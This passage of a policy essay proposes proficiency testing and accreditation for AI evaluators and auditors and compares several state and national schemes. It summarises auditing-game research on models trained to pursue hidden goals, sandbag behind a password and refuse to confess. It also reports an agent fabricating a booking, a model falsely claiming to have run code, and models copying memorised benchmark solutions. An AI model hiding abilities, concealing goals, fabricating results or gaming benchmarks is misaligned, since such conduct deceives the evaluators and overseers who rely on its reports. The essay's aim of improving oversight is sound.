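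OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with Irregular. There are so few specialized contractors that dropping one could leave developers with less testing just as their models become more dangerous. An accreditor would face the same problem if it wanted to withdraw a contractor's approval. CLIA's officials can limit a laboratory's certificate to certain tests, and a similar power would let an accreditor stop a contractor from running hacking tests without closing the whole firm.

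### Singapore's accredited testing firms

The new schemes judge applicants mainly on documents, credentials and past work. Their published rules do not describe a practical test in which an applicant must find something the examiner already knows about. The table compares four schemes and one proposal.

| Scheme | Who approves testers or auditors | Who can withdraw approval | Must developers hire one? |
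|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | AI Verify Foundation | The foundation, at yearly renewal | No |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | A new accreditation program | A new overseer of auditors | No |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency, under rules due by January 2028 | The same agency | No |
| California's AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register from January 2029 | The same agency can remove them from the registry | Only if another law requires an audit |
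| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer chooses its auditor | No body named | Yes, every year from 2028 |

Singapore is the only one of these that has begun to accredit testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, announced its scheme in May 2026. The scheme grew out of a trial that tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The foundation has since launched the scheme and announced its first accredited firms.

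AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires a firm to show a relevant track record, sound finances, enough capacity to do the work and a commitment to do business in Singapore. The foundation also checks the testing services the firm claims to offer against published guidelines. One set of guidelines covers five main risks of large language models, the tests to use for each and how to interpret the results. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

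The scheme accredits firms that test generative AI applications, such as a company's chatbot, so accreditation is only weak evidence that a firm could measure a frontier model's ability to attack a network. The foundation warns that accreditation applies to a defined set of risks and does not guarantee that a system is safe. The firm's assessment also does not cover changes the developer makes afterwards.

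Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, thought the scheme would help define good testing. He said in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may only run public question sets or generic prompts against a client's system, which he considered a useful start but not enough. His firm had expressed interest in joining the scheme, so it may benefit if certification separates it from cheaper rivals.

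A comparison with guidelines could expose a firm that uses only generic prompts, but it is less likely to expose one that chooses the right method and applies it carelessly. Proficiency testing can find that kind of weakness in a medical laboratory.

### A proposed overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine a developer's whole organization, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Their January 2026 paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

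Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

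These levels mainly describe access and thoroughness. A careless auditor with full access could still reach the wrong conclusion, so the paper also proposes checks on the auditors. An accreditation program would certify auditors at several tiers, with endorsements for specialties. A separate non-profit would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the non-profit's standards. The model for this oversight is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

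The overseer would have much the same role as HHS does with CAP. Experience with CLIA suggests that the details of this oversight would matter a great deal. For example, HHS's rate of disparity can stay low even when an accreditor misses every serious deficiency. The paper also recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analyses of audit quality. These could provide a second check, although the paper's summary does not specify how to measure that quality.

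To limit developers' influence, the paper also calls for disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Its contributors include staff from METR and other organizations that might seek accreditation. These contributors know the work well but have an interest in how the rules turn out.

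### California's approval without a duty to be audited

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of approved auditor called an independent verification organization. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for approval and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The first approvals could come later, because the deadline applies to the rules.

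An applicant will have to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and provide documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. Developers may pay the organization at market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The law does not rule out a practical test, so the agency could add one when it writes the criteria.

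The grounds for suspension include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, conduct that casts doubt on the organization's competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. Such lapses might include a contractor leaving its test machines connected to the internet. But SB 813 does not require developers to use an approved organization, so an organization that lost its approval could still test models for any developer that hired it, unless another law prevented this.

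The legal benefit to developers is modest. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have had a new state commission set both minimum and advanced standards. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, advised by working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies.

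From 1 January 2029, the second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A contractor that only measures a model's hacking ability might therefore not have to register.

To register, an auditor must list any accreditations and describe its procedures, including the basis for any claim that they are accurate. The state does not have to test that claim. Once registered, the auditor must use staff who together have the necessary skills, disclose in every report what it could not examine, and keep its records for ten years.

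The rules on auditor independence became weaker before the law passed. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later might still go easy on it. The final law keeps a 12-month wait before people who worked for the company on the matter under audit can take part in the audit.

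Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law also protects employees who report their own firm. This protection may prove to be one of the law's more useful parts, since a former employee's complaint exposed the faulty tests at Maryland General Hospital.

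Registration fees could be a problem for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 100 registered auditors had to cover the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. This is only a rough guide, because the final version differs and many more firms might register.

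### Illinois's yearly audits without an approving body

By contrast, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

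The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. As in California, payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, though it may require the auditor to read the material on site and restrict note-taking.

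The Act's audit section lets the developer choose its auditor and does not name anyone to approve or remove auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. The auditor must sign its report and describe its methods and conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Outsiders will be able to compare the reports if the redactions leave enough detail.

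The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed the safety framework it wrote. The auditor does not have to run its own tests on the model. A developer that sets a lenient threshold for dangerous capabilities and stays within it could therefore receive a favourable audit.

A yearly audit could also become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make some conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as governance. The Illinois audit is better suited to these slow-changing things.

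Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those fines are about 0.2 and 0.6 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer may worry more about a published report that criticizes it than about the fines.

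The Act will also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. A cyberattack by a model generally counts only if it causes death, injury or damage on a very large scale, so the break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably not have qualified. The duty also falls on developers rather than contractors, even though in Meta's case the contractor discovered the problem.

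### Voluntary promises and neighbouring certificates

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. The evaluators must know both the risk and how to test for it, and must have suitable information security. A developer is exempt if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. This could happen, because few firms do this work, but the exemption also gives developers a reason to define "qualified" strictly. Because the developer appoints the evaluator, the Code does not settle who checks the evaluator.

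Other certificates have similar names but cover different work. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. In February 2025, Singapore began accrediting the bodies that certify companies against it (Singapore Accreditation Council, *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify companies against the standard. A certifier that judges management procedures well may still be unable to measure what a model can do, just as a laboratory with excellent records can report the wrong glucose level.

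BSI has also begun to test finished AI applications for correct answers, relevance and toxic language, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. It is seeking official designation to assess certain biometric systems, such as emotion recognition, under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires an outside assessment before some high-risk products can be sold. This is closer to CLIA than the voluntary Code is, because the assessment is mandatory and the assessor needs official approval. The requirements for these systems take effect in December 2027 and cover particular uses of AI rather than frontier models in general.

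CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity firms, accredits penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. In July 2026 it added an optional module for testers that use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* says the module comes under CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary process. The module covers how a firm uses AI, so it would not prove that the firm can test a frontier model. But an accreditor of AI testers could copy the complaints and disciplinary process, which lets clients complain between renewals.

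The British government is working on the skills of AI testers. It published a plan for improving outside assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In June 2026 it launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. The consortium is to draft a code of ethics and a competency framework for firms that assess AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). If the framework states precisely what a tester should be able to do, an accreditor could use it to design a practical examination.

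## Applying proficiency testing to AI testers

Proficiency testing would give accreditors the practical examination their schemes lack. The AI tester corresponds to the laboratory, the model to the specimen, and the analyte to some property of the model, such as its ability to break into computer networks or its tendency to flatter users. An examiner would give every tester the same models, ask the same questions about them and mark the answers against a target.

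Some answers would be numbers, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can complete, and others would be yes or no, such as whether a model has a hidden fault. An examiner can be confident of the correct yes-or-no answer by using a known-answer model, one trained to have a property that the tester must find.

### Which features of PT have a counterpart

| Feature of PT under CLIA | Counterpart for AI testers | Position in 2026 |
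|---|---|---|
| A certificate the laboratory can lose | Approval to test frontier models | A few approval schemes, with no practical test in their published rules |
| Identical samples | The same frozen copy of a model | Easy with open-weight models, harder with models that a company hosts and updates |
| A known target | A planted property or a trusted measurement | Researchers have built dozens of suitable models |
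| Uniform criteria | One marking scheme for everyone | Tried between two government institutes |
| Repetition | Several rounds a year with new models | Occasional joint exercises, each on a different subject |
| Ordinary handling | The usual staff, methods and hours | No rule |
| A ban on outside help | No sharing of answers before the deadline | No rule |
| Published results | Scores for each tester | Exercises publish results about models, not grades for testers |

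Identical samples are in one way easier to supply for AI testing than for medical testing, because copies of a model are exact and don't spoil. But a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, whereas a blood sample has a single glucose level. Testers therefore have to run each task several times, and part of any disagreement between them will be due to chance.

An accreditor would need to apply the ban on outside help carefully, because Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors form consortia or subcontract when they lack some of the expertise they need. If the accreditor forbade this in an examination, a tester that followed its normal routine could break the rules, as hospital laboratories did when they sent PT samples out for confirmation. CLIA's solution would also work here. The tester would do its own part of the work and state what it would have sent elsewhere.

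### Joint exercises between government institutes

Government institutes have already run some of the same tests. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a page by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

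The Network held its first joint exercise in November 2024. Its second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third dealt with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and other institutes translated the tasks and checked the results in their own languages. This arrangement could not show whether two institutes would have reached the same result independently. Marking also proved hard, as two AI models used as judges disagreed with human markers on about 23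 and 28 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

The other half, on hacking, came closer to a PT event. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two models on 119 tasks, with common settings and ten attempts per task. Each institute then changed different settings to see what effect they had. The aim was to improve methods rather than grade the institutes.

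Repetition matters because the results varied between attempts. Of the 79 tasks in the easier set, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the second model did the same with 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The published accounts also contain the kind of reporting error that PT penalizes. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. A laboratory that swapped two results on a PT form would have both marked wrong, even if its measurements were accurate.

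### Singapore and Korea test the same three models

The Singapore and Korean institutes came closest to a comparison between two laboratories. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 office and customer-service jobs, such as sending a new employee a welcome email without revealing a colleague's password. Each institute wrote six of the jobs and both ran all 12, with ten runs per job for each model.

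They agreed on the marking criteria in advance and used the same AI model as judge. But each built its own harness, the software that presents the tasks, supplies the tools and records what the model does. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did everything correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Jobs written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
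| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results differ by less than 5 percentage points, although Baek and colleagues emphasize how difficult it was to reproduce results. On the Korean jobs, Singapore left out 17 runs that hit a limit before they finished. If those runs count as failures, all three Korean pairs agree to within 2 points, so a small difference in the marking rules explains much of the disagreement.

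Model B on Singapore's jobs is the exception, with a gap of 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, that is about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. They are not fully independent, because ten runs share each job, and this is the largest of six gaps, so luck may account for some of it. Singapore and Korea disagreed almost entirely about correctness. Singapore found Model B fully safe in every run, and Korea did in all but one.

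The institutes also disagreed about which model was best. On the Korean jobs, Model B met the largest share of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, while Model A met the largest share in Korea's. A company choosing a model on that measure could have picked a different one depending on which institute's results it used.

Nobody can tell from these figures which institute was right, because there was no known target. Both institutes also used the same judge. If it was too lenient, it was too lenient for both, and comparing their results would not reveal the error, just as a peer-group grade does not reveal a faulty calibrator's bias.

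A numerical examination of this kind would need many more runs. If a model's true success rate is 50 percent, a tester that does everything right but runs only 60 trials has a standard error of 6.5 points. With an acceptance limit of 10 points around the true value, it would fail about 12 percent of the time by chance. With 625 independent trials, the standard error falls to 2 points, and the tester would almost never fail by chance.

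### Games with a planted fault

Auditing games supply the known target that the joint exercises lacked. One group trains a model to have a hidden property, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others asked four teams to investigate a model trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. Three of the teams found the goal. The game included no models without a fault, so a team that reported a fault in every model would not have been penalized.

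*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) corrected this. Sandbagging means a model hides what it can do, which could lead a tester to declare a dangerous model harmless. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged and three did not, though those three could have quirks meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models.

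The rules resembled those of a PT provider. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the red team supplied a secret password, which proved that it was hiding an ability. A sound model could lose no more than 5 points compared with the model it came from. To win, the blue team had to rate every sandbagging model at least 90 percent likely to be sandbagging and every sound model no more than 50 percent likely. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear.

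The blue team lost, judging only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, when it had 160 person-hours. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three sound models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model sound without testing any.

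Someone tossing a coin for each of five models would get one or none right about 19 percent of the time, so the result does not show that the blue team was worse than a coin. Taylor and colleagues accept that they cannot estimate how often such methods work from a single blue team and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game.

Unlike a blood test, a game also cannot be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess, then ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

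The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. The right tool could make a much larger difference for a single behaviour. For example, the agent rarely found by chatting that a target gave researchers at Anthropic nothing but praise, but it found this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models with a tool that made the target write the user's side of a conversation.

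### How many models an examination needs

Suppose an examiner copies CLIA's format of five samples and an 80 percent pass mark, and asks an AI tester whether each of five models has a hidden fault. A tester that tosses a coin for each answer can produce 32 equally likely sets of answers. One set is entirely correct and five contain exactly one mistake, so the tester has a 6 in 32 chance of passing, or about 19 percent. A medical laboratory measuring glucose is far less likely to pass by guessing, because a result counts as correct only if it falls within 8 percent of the target.

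With twenty models, the tester must get at least 16 right. If a is its chance of being right about any one model, its chance of passing is

P = Σ C(20, k) × (1 − a)^k × a^(20 − k), summed from k = 0 to k = 4

| Right about each model | Passes with 5 models | Passes with 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 19% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 34% | 5% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

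Using twenty models makes it much harder for a poor tester to pass and slightly easier for a good one. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but they aren't if the examiner builds all twenty models in the same way. A tester would then get every answer right with the one tool that exposes that method, and might get every answer wrong without it.

The mix of faulty and sound models also matters. If only two of the twenty had a fault, a tester that always answered "no" would score 90 percent. The examiner could use ten faulty and ten sound models and require at least eight right answers in each group. A tester that gave the same answer every time would then always fail, and a guesser would pass about 0.3 percent of the time. But a tester that is right 90 percent of the time would pass about 86 percent of the time instead of 96 percent.

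Asking the tester to name the fault would reduce guessing further, but only if the examiner limits the number of attempts. The agent in *AuditBench* could submit ten predictions, and one correct prediction counted as success. A human tester who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and succeed 71 percent of the time without examining the model.

### What twenty models would cost

Making the models is probably the cheap part. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on either 6,000 sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents. They do not give a price, but if the documents average 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), training on them would take about 1.7 × 10^19 operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 12 hours, which would cost less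 than $100 at a few dollars an hour. Writing the documents with another AI model and training the target not to confess would add to this, but a small accreditor should still be able to afford twenty such models.

Checking the planted faults takes more work, since the examiner must know that each one is really there. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened smaller models from *AuditBench* for how clearly each one showed its supposed behaviour compared with the original model, then used the seven they kept. An examiner that skipped this step might fail a tester for missing a fault that barely existed.

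The testers' time would cost the most. The blue team spent 160 hours on five models, or 32 hours per model, so twenty models would take 640 hours. Three rounds a year would take 1,920 hours, roughly one full-time employee's work for the year. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $288,000 a year for each tester. A contractor the size of Irregular could afford this more easily than a non-profit with five employees.

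A design that takes less work, about 670 hours, would use seven models in each of three rounds and mark the year's 21 answers together. With a pass mark of 17, a guesser would pass about 0.4 percent of the time. But a tester that became careless in January might keep its approval until December.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Known-answer models may lack commutability, which in laboratory testing means that a control sample behaves like a real patient's. Their faults are planted, unlike those that testers will look for in real models, so a tester might learn to recognize the traces that planting leaves and miss faults that arise naturally.

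*AuditBench* contains evidence that this could happen. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in four groups of models, each trained with a different combination of methods. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that read or alter a model's internal workings raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest. In laboratory terms, the methods responded differently to the same analyte when only the processing of the sample changed. At least some of these models must therefore be poor substitutes for natural ones.

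It isn't clear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than faults that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave concentrated traces that make a fault easier to detect than one that emerged gradually. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their sandbaggers may be harder to detect than accidental ones, because the red team trained the behaviour in directly and the models did not need to plan it in written reasoning that a tester could read. An examination that used only models with planted faults could therefore overrate or underrate a tester.

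Kane and colleagues offer a way to study this, because they tried the same method on both kinds of fault. They briefly trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more readily than one that does not. The method distinguished five models with planted faults from sound ones, which ten standard prompting attacks had failed to do.

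The case with a natural fault was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Other researchers had discovered this with a large automated search of prompts, which found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With only 5 percent of the adjustable parameters free to change, the model reached 64 percent of its fully trained score for false claims about code, and zero for the other two behaviours. The method's results for this natural fault were thus much like its results for planted ones.

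That is only one method, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with others in a realistic audit. A proper commutability study would test several methods on both planted and natural faults and check whether the methods that do well on one kind also do well on the other. The examiner could then discard models whose planted faults give misleading results.

An examiner could also use natural faults directly, which would require no commutability study but would make the answer key less certain. The search that found no angry outbursts did not prove that the model never has them, so a tester who reported one might be right and the answer key wrong. The same can happen with planted faults, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their original model already had. An examiner should therefore ask about named properties, or let testers submit evidence of faults the examiner did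 not expect.

### Too few testers and rapid change

If every member of the Network took part in an examination, there would be just ten participants, CLIA's minimum for a peer group. Only three institutes ran the common hacking tests in the third exercise, and only two built separate harnesses for the data-leak study. Recruiting testers from outside the Network would not help much. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), surveys of auditors describe a fragmented field without shared standards or tools, concentrated in well-resourced places.

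An examiner who has planted the answer can mark a single tester against it without needing a consensus. This can also work for numerical answers. In the sandbagging game, the examiner could use the password to measure the model's full performance, then ask testers to estimate that score and mark their estimates against it. Consensus would still be necessary for questions that nobody can answer independently, such as how much a model would help a real criminal.

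Rapid change is a more serious difficulty, because an AI examination can become outdated within months, whereas a PT provider can send out HbA1c samples for decades. *AuditBench* and the sandbagging game both relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, which was far behind the frontier by 2026. Skill at questioning a chatbot of that generation may not carry over to an agent that works for hours and suspects it is being tested. Baek and colleagues saw an early sign of this when an agent that could not open a booking site decided it was in a demonstration and made up the reservation.

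The examiner would therefore have to rebuild its models for each round on the best open-weight model available. Training costs are low enough to make this possible, though the examiner would have to repeat its checks each time. The examiner would also have to keep the answers secret until the round is over and then retire the models. The models from *AuditBench* and the sandbagging game are public, so testers can practise on them, but an accreditor can no longer use them for a fair examination.

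Open-weight models are still behind the frontier. Testing skills that only the newest systems demand would require a developer to plant faults in its own model. The developer would then know the answers and could leak them to the tester, whose client it may also be. The accreditor could reduce this risk by choosing the faults itself and changing them after the developer had handed over the method for planting them.

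### Security and special effort

Sending a frontier model to ten organizations would create ten chances to steal it, so testers could work on a secure server that the examiner controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that such infrastructure can allow deeper outside scrutiny with limited loss of security, but notes a gap between what is possible and what organizations have put in place. For most purposes, the examiner could also plant harmless faults in the model. For example, a model that secretly flatters its users would test an auditor's skill without endangering anyone if it leaked.

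An examination run on the examiner's secure server would not reveal weaknesses in the tester's own machines. It would not have shown, for example, that Irregular's machines were open to the internet. The accreditor would therefore also have to inspect the tester's equipment.

Testers would also try harder on an examination than on ordinary work, as the blood lead laboratories did. They could assign their best staff, spend three weeks on a model that would normally get one, or run each task fifty times. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes automated checks that take a few days, fuller tests that take one to two weeks, and intensive tests that take several weeks. An examiner could ask which of these a tester's clients usually buy and set a matching time limit, starting when the tester receives the models. Taylor and colleagues used time limits to imitate a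 real testing exercise, though they allowed unlimited preparation beforehand.

Disguised samples may be easier to arrange for AI than for medicine. An AI accreditor needs only one cooperative developer, which could order a routine test and supply a version of its new model for which the correct results are already known. The tester would have no reason to treat the job differently. With so few developers and testers, the arrangement might become known, but occasional disguised models would still be a deterrent.

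### What a failing tester could lose

An AI tester that failed proficiency testing could usually keep operating, unlike a laboratory, because the new accreditation laws either let the developer choose the tester or do not require one. Developers also decide who gets access to their models, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out, and a developer might prefer a tester that misses faults.

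An accreditor could still make passing valuable. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practices. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI systems. A tester that repeatedly failed the examination could lose that protection or its eligibility for government work, and insurers could refuse to rely on its reports. It could keep testing, but developers would have a reason to hire someone else.

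Imposing such penalties would be unwise before anyone knows what a competent tester can achieve. In its early account of its work, UK AISI judged the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify that a system was safe. An examination would certify only that a tester can find certain faults, but even that may be too much for some faults. With an 80 percent pass mark, the blue team in the sandbagging game would have failed both phases, and because there was no second team, we don't know whether a better one could have passed.

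The first few rounds should therefore carry no penalty, like CAP's early surveys, and include models with faults that vary in how hard they are to find. If nearly every tester misses a fault, the result is little evidence about any one tester's skill, so the examiner should leave that model out of the grade and publish the failure as a gap in the science. If half of the testers find the fault, the examiner can use that model to separate good testers from poor ones.

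## Applying manufacturer certification to AI benchmarks and test software

If every AI tester uses the same faulty benchmark, comparing their results will not reveal the fault. Certifying manufacturers can catch this kind of fault in medical test kits at the factory. To apply the same approach to AI testing, an accreditor has to decide who counts as the manufacturer.

The closest match to a test manufacturer is whoever makes the measuring tool, which consists of the benchmark's tasks, the harness that presents them and the program that scores the answers. Many testers use tools they did not build, so one correction by the maker can fix the results of every tester who uses the tool. A tester that writes its own harness is more like a laboratory that develops its own test.

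The model developer also makes and sells a product, but in a test its model is the specimen. The developer decides which version the tester receives, which safeguards it has, and how long the tester can use it. The developer could therefore certify what it provided, but not the measurement.

### Benchmarks with broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that ask a model to fix a known problem in open-source software. A fix counts only if it passes a set of tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers had checked every task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests required a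 function called "get_annotation", but the instructions did not mention that name.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks its model usually passed, and some of their tests might accept incorrect solutions.

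Models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized from the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of certain tasks.

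OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall.

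The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score only 70 percent, so the leading model must have passed about 75 broken tasks. Some of these had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, and the model may have passed others by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the software's change history.

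OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, but an independent audit makes OpenAI's finding more credible. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a review of the whole set that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Unlike a manufacturer that fails NGSP certification, a benchmark maker has no duty to respond.

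Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, did correct its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update of 12 June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher after the update but ranked much as before. The errors had therefore lowered every model's score. This mattered little to anyone who only wanted to know which model was best, but a regulator with a rule that applied above a certain score could have applied it too late.

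Epoch's announcement does not give the size of the change. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from about 35 to 72.5 percent. The correction probably cannot explain the whole increase. Even if the model had solved all 12 corrected problems in that tier and none of the seven removed ones, its score would have risen only to about 70 percent.

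FrontierMath also raises a question about independence, because OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does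 before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

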